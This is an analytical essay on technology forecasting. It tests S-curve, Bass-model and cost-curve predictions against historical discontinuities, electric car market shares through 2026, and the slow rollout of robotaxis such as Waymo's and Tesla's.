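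Sometimes the next advance comes very late. Katja Grace (2020) describes how, in about a hundred years, Egyptian builders raised the record for the tallest structure to 146.5 metres with five successive pyramids. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. After the steamship *Great Eastern* set a record for size in 1858, shipbuilders took about forty years to build a larger one.

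Stacks of S-curves are also easier to identify in retrospect. Henderson treated optical lithography as one technology that outlived its predicted limits, while Adner and Kapoor divided it into several technologies that replaced one another. Both descriptions are reasonable, but an analyst who draws the boundaries afterwards can describe almost any continued progress as a stack. A forecaster should therefore say beforehand what would count as a new technology.

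### How often a new approach brings a jump

If a new technology starts far above the old one, the overall trend will jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for such jumps in 38 historical trends and measured each one in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a technology that had been improving by two units a year went from 600 units to 800 in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

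Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve had a jump equal to at least a hundred years that was also clearly outside the earlier trend. These figures overstate how common jumps are in technology generally, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. They began with about ninety suggestions of sudden change, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Even so, the large, clear jumps accounted for only 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend.

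Ten events produced all of these large, clear jumps. Judging from Grace's descriptions, six involved a new kind of technology: the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, were mostly much larger versions of familiar things. The Pyramid of Djoser and the George Washington Bridge are harder to classify.

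Many other new approaches brought no jump. The capacity of transatlantic cables rose smoothly when optical fibre replaced copper. Penicillin did not cause an abrupt fall in American deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the neural network that made an important advance in image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Nobody has counted all the new approaches that could have caused a jump, so the study can't show how likely the next one is to cause one. Grace lists the role of a "new kind of thing" among the questions still to investigate.

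Superconductors also passed a supposed limit. They carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, and physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature, and a year later another worked above 90 kelvin. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, then began rising by 5.7 kelvin a year. Sharp changes in the rate of progress occurred in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore be a sign of faster progress to come, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

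A few jumps were predictable. Early aeroplanes became faster year by year, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then they were roughly four times as fast as the best liners, so the record jumped even though aircraft had improved gradually. Ballistic missiles also had to be fast before they could cross the Atlantic. They are unpowered for most of their flight, so they need a speed of about 7,000 knots to get across, far above that of any aircraft of the 1950s. Grace argues that someone who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted that the speed of transatlantic weapons would jump once rockets could cross the Atlantic. That forecaster would have estimated the date from the new technology's past progress, without needing to know the limits of the old one.

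## Electric vehicles

Forecasters have published predictions about electric cars for almost thirty years, and many can now be checked because their target dates have passed or are close. Electric cars also suit S-curves well. They replace an older product that does the same job, so forecasters can measure their progress as a share of one market. They are already on sale, so nobody has to guess a launch date.

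According to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), a quarter of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 were electric. Like most forecasters, the agency counts both battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine.

| Year | Electric share of new cars sold worldwide |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 2% |
| 2020 | about 4% |
| 2021 | about 9% |
| 2022 | 14% |
| 2023 | 18% |
| 2024 | just over 20% |
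| 2025 | 25% |
| 2026 | 29% (forecast) |

The 2018 figure comes from Metals Mine's *1 In 4 Cars Sold Globally Is An Electric Vehicle* (2026), which cites the IEA. For 2020, the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2023* (2023) gives less than 5 per cent, while SCNAT's *Global EV Outlook 2023* (2023), a Swiss summary of the same report, gives around 4 per cent. The forecast for 2026 comes from the IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026).

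Electric car sales rose by about 3.5 million in each of the five years to 2025. This growth was fast but linear, and did not accelerate as the early part of a logistic curve does. It then slowed in 2026, when sales in the first ten months were 17.5 million, only 5 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Haberler's *Dünyada elektrikli araç satışı ekimde 2,09 milyonla yıllık yüzde 8 arttı* (2026). The electric share is still rising, partly because total car sales are falling. The IEA reports that they fell by around 5 per cent in the first half of the year.

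### Forecasts from performance and cost

Christensen devoted a chapter of *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) to electric cars, as an example of how a manager could recognise a disruptive technology early. He compared what the cars could do with what ordinary drivers needed. Drivers wanted a range of about 125 to 150 miles, but most electric cars had only 50 to 80. They also took nearly twenty seconds to reach 60 miles an hour, while drivers wanted to do it in under ten. But he estimated that electric cars were improving by 2 to 4 per cent a year, faster than drivers' needs were growing, so they might eventually be good enough for the main market.

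These figures put the capability date anywhere from 2008 to the early 2050s. A car with an 80-mile range that improves by 4 per cent a year reaches 125 miles in about 11 years, while a car that starts at 50 miles and improves by 2 per cent a year takes about 55 years to reach 150. Range has improved at or slightly above the top rate in Christensen's estimate. The IEA puts the average range of a battery-electric car at almost 380 kilometres (about 235 miles), which implies growth of roughly 4 to 6 per cent a year since 1997.

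Christensen's method predicted performance fairly well, but better performance did not bring rapid adoption everywhere. The average electric car's range is now about ten times what people in many countries drive in a day, yet three-quarters of new cars are still not electric. Christensen also thought the first buyers might be those who wanted a small, limited car, such as parents of teenage drivers, or taxi and delivery firms in crowded Asian cities. Tesla instead began with an expensive sports car. China's best-selling electric car in 2022, a tiny model that cost about $5,000, was much closer to what he had in mind.

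Tony Seba based his forecasts on falling costs. In *Clean Disruption of Energy and Transportation* (2014), he forecast that all new mass-market vehicles would be electric by 2030. In a 2017 talk, he said the cost curve pointed to every new vehicle in the world being electric by 2025, which was 75 percentage points too high. (His forecast with Arbib that year was mainly about self-driving taxis.) For the 2030 forecast to come true, electric cars would have to go from 29 per cent of sales to nearly all of them in four years.

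Seba was right that batteries would become much cheaper. Bond, Butler-Sloss and colleagues (2023) calculate in *X-change*, a report for the clean-energy organisation RMI, that battery costs had fallen by 88 per cent since 2010, or about 17 per cent for each doubling of deployment. Seba's mistake was to expect nearly everyone to switch soon after electric cars became the cheaper choice. Electric cars become cheaper in different years for different countries and sizes of car, and some buyers have nowhere to charge.

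### Analysts who kept raising their forecasts

BloombergNEF, a research company that covers energy markets, builds detailed forecasts from battery costs, car prices and government policies. In 2018 it forecast sales of 11 million electric cars in 2025. In its 2020 outlook, published during the pandemic, it expected electric cars to have 10 per cent of the market in 2025. The actual figures were more than 20 million and 25 per cent. Bond and colleagues found that the company raised its forecast of electric cars' share of world sales in 2030 from 24 to 44 per cent over seven years. In 2017 it forecast that electric cars would have 28 per cent of the Chinese market in 2030, a share they passed in 2022.

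In 2019 the International Energy Agency's main policy scenario put electric cars at 15 per cent of world car sales in 2030. By 2023 the agency had raised its 2030 figure to 35 per cent. The actual share passed 15 per cent in 2023, seven years earlier than in the 2019 scenario.

Bond and colleagues blame such errors on models that treat today's obstacles as permanent. Some omit further falls in battery costs, for example, or hold buyers' attitudes constant. When analysts calculated that the world would run out of cobalt, manufacturers developed batteries that did not need it.

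They also noticed that the IEA had been raising its 2030 figure by about 5 percentage points a year, and calculated that seven more years of this would take it to 70 per cent. At that rate, the 2026 edition would have put the electric share at about 50 per cent in 2030, but the summary of the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) gives around 50 per cent for 2035. It is useful to know that a forecaster has been too cautious, but the size of its past errors is a poor guide to the size of the next one.

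The agency's forecasts for a year ahead have been much more accurate. In April 2023 it correctly expected a share of 18 per cent for that year, and sales in 2025 were in line with its forecast.

The lowest forecasts came from organisations that expected very little change. OPEC expected electric cars to have 11 per cent of world sales in 2030, less than they already had in 2022. The US Energy Information Administration's forecast that they would have 15 per cent of American sales in 2030 looked almost as outdated in 2023. It may still be about right, since the American share was only around 10 per cent in 2025.

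### A line through two points

After so many underestimates, a forecaster in 2023 had good reason to try a curve instead. With the ceiling fixed at 100 per cent, a Fisher-Pry line needs only two market shares. The shares for 2020 and 2022 give:

ln(0.04/0.96) = −3.18

ln(0.14/0.86) = −1.82

The line rises by 1.36 in two years, so k is 0.68. It crosses zero, where the share is 50 per cent, 1.82/0.68 = 2.7 years after 2022, so electric cars should have overtaken all others between 2024 and 2025. The line gives them 56 per cent of sales in 2025, more than twice their actual share.

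The share more than tripled in those two years, which was unusually fast growth. According to the IEA, many countries introduced subsidies for electric cars during the pandemic to support their economies. The fit treats this growth rate as normal for the technology. The table repeats the calculation for other periods and compares each curve with a straight line through the same two shares.

| Years used | k | Date of 50% share | Curve's share for 2025 | Straight line's share for 2025 |
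|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 and 2020 | 0.36 | 2028.9 | 20% | 9% |
| 2020 and 2022 | 0.68 | 2024.7 | 56% | 29% |
| 2018 and 2022 | 0.52 | 2025.5 | 44% | 23% |
| 2018 and 2025 | 0.40 | 2027.8 | – | – |
| 2022 and 2025 | 0.24 | 2029.6 | – | – |

Starting the fit in 2018 instead of 2020 reduces the error, but the curve is still 19 percentage points too high for 2025. Rounding also affects the result. If the share in 2020 was 5 per cent instead of 4, the fit for 2020 to 2022 puts the halfway date about six months later.

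From the 2018 and 2020 figures, the S-curve gave 20 per cent for 2025, much closer to the actual figure than the straight line's 9 per cent. It also beat BloombergNEF's 2020 forecast. For forecasts made two years later, the straight line was only 4 points too high, while the S-curve was 31 points too high. The S-curve was useful for anticipating faster growth from a very low level, but it was badly wrong once the yearly increases stopped growing.

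Estimating the ceiling from the data would not have helped. The only logistic curve that passes through the shares for 2020, 2022 and 2025 has a ceiling of about 26 per cent, and the IEA expects the share to exceed that in 2026. Fitted ceilings tend to be close to the latest observed values.

### RMI's S-curves

Bond and colleagues forecast electric car sales more carefully than by fitting a curve to two points. They noted that sales had been growing by nearly 60 per cent a year, and that at this rate all cars sold would be electric within five years. Since that was implausible, they used two S-curves with a ceiling of 100 per cent, a Gompertz curve for the low end of their forecast and a logistic curve for the high end. The forecast was that electric cars would make up 62 to 86 per cent of world car sales in 2030.

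They tested both curves on past data. In Norway, early S-curve forecasts had been too high, and the Gompertz curve did better until electric cars had about 29 per cent of sales, when the logistic curve became more accurate. For mobile phones, the logistic forecast was too high and the Gompertz too low. These were only two cases, and both technologies succeeded. Electric cars had 14 per cent of world sales when they made their forecast, so the Norwegian test favoured the low end of their range.

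Even the low end of the forecast range, 62 per cent by 2030, now looks too high. A Gompertz curve that passes through 14 per cent in 2022 and 62 per cent in 2030 gives 31 per cent for 2025 and 38 per cent for 2026. A logistic curve from 14 to 86 per cent over the same period gives 39 and 50 per cent. The actual share was 25 per cent in 2025, and the IEA expects 29 per cent for 2026. Rising from there to 62 per cent by 2030 would take more than 8 points a year, about twice the recent pace.

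RMI's *The EV Revolution in Five Charts and Not Too Many Numbers* (2023), which summarises the report, adds that electric cars could outsell cars with combustion engines "as early as 2026". Alvarez's *Gas cars drop below half of global car sales for the first time* (2026) reports that petrol cars fell below that share in 2026. But battery-electric cars had only 17 per cent of sales, and many of the remaining cars sold were hybrids that still burn petrol.

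RMI called the consensus forecast that electric vehicles would make up about 40 per cent of car sales in 2030 "a contrarian position", because it would require growth to slow dramatically. Growth has since slowed, and if the share keeps rising by about 4 points a year from 29 per cent in 2026, it will be around 45 per cent in 2030.

Part of the problem is that countries adopt a technology at different times. Bond and colleagues compared the countries with the most electric cars and found that their adoption curves looked very similar, with about six years from 1 to 10 per cent of sales and about another six to 80 per cent. They used this pace as a high-end forecast for the world, and it nearly matched their logistic curve. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, a 2026 paper on solar and wind power, supports this use of leading countries, finding that their fastest growth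 is a reliable upper limit for the world.

A hypothetical example shows why global adoption of electric vehicles lags behind adoption in the leading countries. Two countries of equal size follow logistic curves with the same k of 0.60, but one reaches its midpoint in 2022 and the other in 2032. Each takes about seven years to go from 10 to 90 per cent. Their combined share takes almost fifteen, because growth slows for several years near 50 per cent, when the first country has nearly finished and the second has barely begun. A forecaster who saw only the first few years would assume that both countries were moving as fast as the leader.

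### Wagenvoort's corrected estimates

Wagenvoort applied his correction for fitted ceilings that are too low to electric car data from 2010 to 2024. The corrected curves put electric cars at about 70 per cent of new sales in 2030 and more than 25 per cent of all cars on the road. Both figures are above the 65 and 22 per cent in the IEA's scenario for reaching net-zero emissions. The projections are only demonstrations of the method, and he warns that policy changes or supply problems could make them inaccurate.

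The two projections also conflict with each other. Our World in Data's *Tracking global data on electric vehicles* (2024, updated in 2026) counts almost 80 million electric cars in use, about 5 per cent of the world's cars, which implies a total of roughly 1.6 billion. A quarter of that total would be 400 million, so people would have to add about 320 million electric cars between 2026 and 2030. People buy a little over 80 million new cars of all kinds a year, so electric cars would need to average nearly 80 per cent of sales over those five years. That is impossible if their share only reaches 70 per cent at the end. Wagenvoort fitted the two series separately, and the method does not require the results to agree.

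The table brings the forecasts together.

| Forecast | Method | Claim | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen, 1997 | Performance compared with drivers' needs | Gains of 2–4% a year could make electric cars good enough for the main market (no date) | Range improved by roughly 4–6% a year |
| Seba, 2014 | Cost curves | All new mass-market vehicles electric by 2030 | 29% expected in 2026 |
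| Seba, 2017 | Cost curves | All new vehicles electric by 2025 | 25% |
| BloombergNEF, 2018 | Costs and policies | 11 million sales in 2025 | More than 20 million |
| BloombergNEF, 2020 | Costs and policies | 10% of sales in 2025 | 25% |
| IEA, 2019 | Policy scenario | 15% of sales in 2030 | Passed in 2023 |
| IEA, 2023 | Policy scenario | 35% of sales in 2030 | 29% expected in 2026 |
| RMI, 2023 | Gompertz and logistic curves | 62–86% of sales in 2030 | Already below both curves |
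| Wagenvoort, 2026 | Corrected logistic curve | About 70% of sales in 2030 | Needs about 10 points a year from 2026 |

Forecasts from the detailed models were consistently too low, while those from cost curves and S-curves have mostly been too high. This is a small set of well-known forecasts, so it can't show how often each method fails. But it suggests some caution about the IEA's present figure of around 50 per cent for 2035. The agency's long-range figures have been too low before, and a rise of another 4 percentage points a year would take the share to 50 per cent in about 2031.

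### The 5 per cent tipping point

Some forecasters use a threshold instead of a fitted curve. In July 2022 Bloomberg reported that once fully electric cars pass 5 per cent of a country's new car sales, mass adoption tends to follow quickly. The United States had just passed that level. Bloomberg wrote that a quarter of new US car sales could be electric by the end of 2025 if the country followed the 18 others that had passed 5 per cent earlier.

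Any technology that eventually succeeds must pass 5 per cent of sales on its way up, so countries that went on to high shares can't show that 5 per cent was a turning point. Such a threshold is still plausible, because by the time one buyer in twenty chooses an electric car, there are usually some public chargers, a choice of models, and neighbours who can vouch for them. The four countries below, whose figures include plug-in hybrids, had all passed 5 per cent by 2022.

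| Country | Electric share in 2022 | Electric share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | about 90% | 97% |
| China | 29% | almost 55% |
| Germany | 31% | about 30% |
| United States | 8% | about 10% |

Norway fits the claim best. The electric share of its new cars rose from 5 to 90 per cent in a decade, and all but a few per cent are now electric. China's share rose faster at first, by about 10 points a year from 2020 to 2024, then by about 6 in 2025. Global Times' *NEVs gain further ground in China's auto market* (2026) reports that electric and fuel-cell vehicles made up 64.3 per cent of new vehicle sales in October 2026.

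In Germany, the electric vehicle share of sales stopped growing for three years at a level far above 5 per cent. The government ended its purchase subsidy in December 2023, and sales fell in 2024. They rose by 50 per cent in 2025, helped by cheaper models and tax breaks for company cars, but this only returned the share to roughly its 2022 level. *Understanding mass-market electric vehicle adoption* (Enkel and Wintgens, 2025) describes Germany as lagging behind Sweden and the Netherlands.

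The American forecast clearly failed. Electric cars made up 5.8 per cent of US sales in 2022, according to Kelley Blue Book's *18% of New Cars Globally Could Be Electric This Year* (2023). In the first three quarters of 2025, sales of electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, were almost 15 per cent higher than a year earlier. The federal tax credit ended after September, and sales in the last quarter were 45 per cent lower than in the same quarter of 2024. Electric cars' share of sales fell to 6 or 7 per cent, about a quarter of the share Bloomberg's comparison had suggested.

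The last quarter's figures exaggerate the damage, because some people had bought early to get the credit. The end of the credit also distorts later year-on-year comparisons. *Global EV Sales Hit 2.15 Million in September 2026* (Krivevski, 2026) reports that North American sales that month were 44 per cent lower than a year earlier, but September 2025 was the last month of the credit. October 2025 was the first month without it, and AsiaOne's *Global electric vehicle sales return to growth in October* (2026) attributes part of the worldwide growth in October 2026 to the very low American figure a year earlier.

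A tipping point is supposed to be where adoption can continue without help such as the tax credit, so a defender of the 5 per cent rule can't dismiss the end of the credit as an outside shock. Passing 5 per cent didn't make growth self-sustaining in Canada or New Zealand. Canada's electric share fell from nearly 17 to 11 per cent in 2025, partly because a rebate had ended, and New Zealand's electric car sales fell by 70 per cent in 2024 after the government removed a discount.

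### Prices and policy

The price of an electric car relative to a similar petrol car explains more of the differences in electric share between countries. Nearly 70 per cent of battery-electric cars sold in China in 2025 were cheaper than their petrol equivalents even before government incentives, according to the IEA. In Germany, battery-electric cars cost around 20 per cent more on average. In the United States, where most buyers choose SUVs, an electric SUV cost just under 25 per cent more than a petrol one. Among these three countries, electric cars have a larger share where they are cheaper relative to petrol cars, but three cases are too few to separate the effect of price from that of other factors.

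Forecasters who projected battery costs correctly could still get car prices wrong. Battery cells became cheaper, but manufacturers used much of the saving for larger batteries and cars. The IEA estimates that battery-electric cars in Germany would have been roughly 20 per cent cheaper in 2025 without the move to SUVs and other large models since 2021. Their average price premium was therefore higher in 2025 than in 2021.

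Policy can also speed up adoption abruptly. Türkiye taxed battery-electric cars at 10 per cent and conventional cars at 45 to 80 per cent, and the electric share rose from just over 1 per cent in 2022 to more than 20 per cent in 2025. The European Union tightened its limits on carbon dioxide from new cars in 2025, and manufacturers responded with cheaper electric models. *EVs Outsold Gas And Diesel Cars Combined In The EU In October* (Nedelea, 2026) reports that EU registrations of battery-electric cars in October 2026 were 61.4 per cent higher than a year earlier and exceeded those of petrol and diesel cars combined, although hybrids still sold more.

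China bought about six of every ten electric cars sold in 2025. Outside China, electric cars made up about 13 per cent of car sales, compared with 25 per cent worldwide. A single curve fitted to world sales therefore depends heavily on one country's prices and policies. The IEA expects electric car sales in China to stagnate in 2026 while the country's total car market shrinks, which would raise the electric share there to a record.

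Forecasters will soon learn more about how much adoption depends on continuing government support. China reduced its tax exemption for electric cars in 2026. Sales fell in the first quarter, but by April the electric share had reached a record of more than 60 per cent. One would expect this where most electric cars are already the cheaper choice. Norway limited its exemption to cheaper models in 2026 and plans to end it in 2028.

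## Autonomous driving

Forecasters of electric cars had at least a few market shares to work from, but people who predicted the spread of self-driving cars in the 2010s had none, so they had to assume a launch date before they could draw an adoption curve.

An error in the launch date can ruin a forecast even if the rest is right. Suppose a forecaster expects self-driving cars to start with 1 per cent of the market and follow a logistic curve to 95 per cent ten years later. If they follow the same curve but launch five years late, their share at the end of the forecast period will be about 30 per cent. If they launch eight years late, it will be about 4 per cent.

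The launch date also depends on what counts as self-driving. Engineers grade automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 4 car needs no human to take over, but it drives itself only under certain conditions, such as within a set area or in good weather. A Level 5 car has no such limits. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that no company yet claims to have reached Level 5.

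### What the forecasts assumed

Arbib and Seba forecast that self-driving taxis would provide 95 per cent of American passenger miles within ten years of approval. They noted that their starting date of 2021 was in line with announcements by Ford, BMW, Toyota, Audi and Nissan, and the only other starting years they suggested were earlier, 2019 and 2020. They treated the engineering as almost finished, since they expected manufacturers to begin building fully autonomous cars in 2017 and wrote that regulation, not technical capability, would determine how much autonomy the cars used on the road.

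Their ceiling of 95 per cent came from a judgement about who would keep their own cars. They expected 20 to 25 per cent of rural users to do so, because taxis in thinly populated areas would be slow to arrive and would often travel empty. They expected few people elsewhere to keep theirs.

*Rethinking Transportation 2020–2030* predicted a rapid shift to self-driving taxis because they would be so cheap. RethinkX, which published the report, calculated that a ride would cost 16 cents a mile in 2021, compared with 65 cents for buying and running a new petrol car and 34 cents for running one that was already paid off. It knew of no market in which a tenfold cost difference had failed to cause a disruption. RethinkX argued that once the taxis had 10 to 20 per cent of passenger travel, their growth would reinforce itself, because more taxis would mean shorter waits, while petrol stations and repair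 shops would close and make owning a car more expensive. This is a reasonable mechanism for an S-curve, but it depends on the taxis being that cheap.

McKinsey's *Automotive revolution* (2016) started from a similar launch date but reached a much lower figure. It considered fully autonomous cars unlikely to be on sale before 2020, and its "progressive scenario", which was not a central estimate, had them making up 15 per cent of new cars sold in 2030. The two forecasts disagree about speed, even though one measures miles and the other sales. A busy taxi fleet can carry a large share of passengers while making up a small share of sales, but McKinsey also expected at most about one new car in ten to be a shared vehicle in 2030. Outsiders can't easily check McKinsey's forecast, which came from interviews with more than 30 industry experts and a private market model.

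Mohammad Lavasani used the Bass model. He published the work with two colleagues as Lavasani, Jin and Du (2016), in *Market Penetration Model for Autonomous Vehicles*, and his dissertation, Sadat Lavasani Bozorg (2016), in *Potential Implication of Automated Vehicle Technologies on Travel Behavior and System Modeling*, gives the details. No sales data existed, so he borrowed every constant:

- The launch year, 2025, was an assumption.
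- The ceiling was one car for 75 per cent of American households, or about 87 million cars, based on the share of Americans who use the internet.
- The imitation constant, q, was 0.34, from sales of the Toyota Prius hybrid.
- The constant for independent buyers, p, was 0.001, a value he chose because it lay between his estimates for the first cars and for mobile phones.

The model gave 1.3 million sales by 2030, 36 million by 2040 and saturation in 2059. In the plain Bass model, these constants put peak sales 17 years after launch, in 2042. But Lavasani also estimated q for ordinary cars since 1920 and got 0.09, which would move the peak to about 2074. He tested how the results changed with market size and the extra price of a self-driving car, but not with the launch year. Raising the extra price from $10,000 to $30,000 delayed adoption by only about a year, which he treated as a weakness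 of the model.

Todd Litman's *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (2026) relies on analogies with earlier car features. Automatic transmissions took about 50 years to go from first sale to saturation, and air bags took 25 years even with a federal mandate at the end. Hybrids, on sale since 1997, still have only about 4 per cent of the market. Litman assumes that Level 5 cars will go on sale in the late 2020s, and forecasts that autonomous cars will make up 2 to 5 per cent of new sales in the 2030s, 20 to 40 per cent in the 2040s and 80 to 100 per cent in the 2060s.

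Litman's best argument is about how long cars last. He calculates that most travel could be autonomous by 2045 only if almost every car built after 2035 were autonomous and owners scrapped many working cars. The argument is weaker for robotaxis, since people can switch to them without replacing a car. His analogies are also open to question. He compares autonomous driving to automatic transmissions, but a transmission is an option on a car that somebody was going to buy anyway, while a robotaxi is a service. He gives electric cars a cycle of "100+ years" by counting from the 1800s, and his April 2026 edition still puts them at about 1 per cent of sales.

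| Forecast | Assumed launch | Forecast level | Basis for the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbib and Seba | 2021 | 95% of US passenger miles within ten years | Cost per mile |
| *Automotive revolution* | 2020 or later | Up to 15% of new cars in 2030 | Interviews and a private model |
| Lavasani and colleagues | 2025 | 87 million US cars by 2059 | Sales of hybrids, use of phones and the internet |
| Litman | Late 2020s | 80–100% of new cars in the 2060s | Earlier car features |

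Neither of the last two forecasts was based on evidence about the launch date, so their agreement is not independent support for either, though both authors have cited it that way. Lavasani noted that the results in the dissertation seemed to agree with Litman's 2014 edition, and Litman now calls his own results approximately consistent with Lavasani's. Litman writes that reliable Level 5 driving may be five years away or 25. That 20-year range should carry over to every later date in his forecast, but his table gives each stage a single decade.

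Other forecasts from the period were bolder. In one scenario in Roland Berger's *Automotive Insights 2016*, robotaxi companies would take more than a third of the world's car travel market by 2030. Consultancy.eu's *Autonomous vehicles to drive half of kilometres travelled in EU by 2030* describes a 2017 forecast by the consultancy Strategy&, which didn't expect fully autonomous cars to be publicly available until after 2025, leaving less than five years for them to reach that share. TRB's *Realistic Timing Estimates for Automated Vehicle Implementation*, a summary of an American research review, notes that most studies assume automated vehicles will become dominant, and that little research supports this assumption.

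Readers also tend to leave out the forecast's conditions. In *The Great Transportation Wormhole*, the planning writer Dave Biggs (2017) repeated the 95 per cent forecast as a prediction for 2030, without mentioning regulatory approval. RethinkX's later web page *Transport-as-a-Service* gives only the ten years from approval, while its *Transport* page still gives 2030. In the original forecast, the ten years start when Level 5 cars are approved for widespread use, so on a strict reading they have not begun.

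### What companies promised

Company promises differ from other forecasts because executives know about unpublished progress and can decide what to launch, but also want to attract investors and engineers. Few executives based their dates on an S-curve or on Kuhn's idea of paradigm shifts. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year. General Motors and the ride-hailing company Lyft planned to deploy thousands of self-driving cars in 2018.

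Brooks keeps a list of 20 such predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them had target years up to 2025, and by his count none had come true by January 2026, even late. His standard is strict, since he doesn't count a car as self-driving if it sometimes needs help from a remote human. Someone who counts taxis with nobody in the front seats might well conclude that some of the predictions came true several years late.

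These failures are not evidence against S-curves. But Arbib and Seba were reassured by the carmakers' announcements when they chose 2021, so the date they forecast reflected the carmakers' optimism. Agreement among several companies was weak evidence, because none wanted to announce a later date than its rivals.

### What has launched

In October 2020, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, began offering the public taxi rides with nobody in the driver's seat in part of the Phoenix area. By a loose definition, the launch came slightly before the date Arbib and Seba assumed, but the spread to other places came late. The table combines Brooks's figures for cities and vehicles with Waymo's own announcements of paid rides.

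| Date | US cities | Vehicles | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 1 | – | – |
| May 2024 | – | – | 50,000 |
| January 2025 | 3 | – | – |
| April–May 2025 | 4 | 1,500 | 250,000 |
| August 2025 | 5 | about 1,840 | – |
| End of 2026 (plan) | 10 | – | – |

Rides increased fivefold in about a year, growth one would expect early in an S-curve, but progress hasn't been smooth. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks still expected in mid-2026 that Waymo would reach ten cities that year, but reported that it had stopped driving on freeways in May after several safety incidents.

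Other American services are much smaller or have closed. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not open about what had happened. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024. Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco.

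Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat. Musk said in October that it would grow to 500 cars that year, but by November he was promising only to double the fleet. He had also wanted the service to expand to six more cities by the end of the year, but according to Brooks it reached none. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla's robotaxis still had a human in the car or following in another.

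China has services on a similar scale to Waymo's. Baidu began charging for rides in cars with no staff on board in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022, and reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in late October 2025.

Robotaxis still account for a tiny share of travel. Arbib and Seba expected 26 million of them to carry Americans 5.7 trillion passenger miles in 2030, or about 219,000 passenger miles per vehicle. If each of Waymo's roughly 1,840 cars in August 2025 had matched that annual rate, the fleet would have provided about 0.01 per cent of the 4 trillion passenger miles that Americans travel in a year.

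The low price hasn't arrived either. Brooks puts Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year at the end of 2025. Even if Waymo had doubled its fleet since August and each car carried passengers for 600 miles a day, an implausible distance in city traffic, that revenue would come to more than 40 cents a mile, compared with the 16 cents in the forecast. Riders are therefore paying more than it costs to run a car they already own, which removes the main reason Arbib and Seba gave for a ten-year transition. Cheaper vehicles and fewer human helpers could still bring the price down. Litman expects autonomous cars to cost more per mile than ordinary private cars but less than taxis with drivers.

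### Why the launch slipped

A car that handles ordinary traffic well may still meet situations its engineers didn't prepare for. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm the decision. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came faster than the staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions, and Waymo paused the service. The procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, so the problem appeared only when a large one affected many cars at once.

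Engineers can't list every unusual road situation in advance, and each one is rare, so progress on common situations doesn't show how much work remains. Brooks describes a Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a lorry outside his house while the driver was unloading a long pallet. He stood in front of the car to stop it. A human driver would have seen what was happening and turned around.

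Proving that a car is safe takes a long time for a related reason. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If an autonomous car had the same death rate, r, the chance of it driving n miles without a death would be:

P = e^(−rn)

To be 95 per cent confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, a company must drive enough miles without a death to bring P down to 0.05, which makes n about 3/r, or 250 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take 50 years to drive that far. Minor crashes are common enough to provide evidence sooner, but they are an imperfect guide to fatal ones. A major software update also makes the earlier miles less relevant.

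Approval comes one place at a time. Arbib and Seba thought a national decision would be faster, but expected competition between cities and states to be enough. In April 2026, Washington, D.C.'s transport department was still working towards recommendations for deploying self-driving cars there, according to DDOT's *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (2026). Success in one city doesn't guarantee that the cars will work in another. None of the ten cities in Waymo's plan for 2026 regularly gets heavy snow.

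The human helpers also make costs harder to forecast. Besides remote staff, Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks considers the rate of human intervention the key measure for the industry because it will determine whether the services make money, but a forecaster who counts only cars and cities could miss it.

### How far the dates have moved

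Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. He predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in ten major American cities before 2025 or in 50 of the 100 largest before 2028. Waymo operated in five cities at the end of 2025. In mid-2026 Brooks declared the second prediction correct 18 months early, since Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to 50 in a single year to prove him wrong.

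Brooks's record is better than the executives', but a "no earlier than" prediction is easier to get right because it stays correct however late the event happens, or if it never does. The result is less clear for his prediction that no major city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like this, eight years early. He gives himself partial credit because remote humans help the cars and the cars don't always stop where he wants. Both points are true, but most riders would probably say that the service had arrived.

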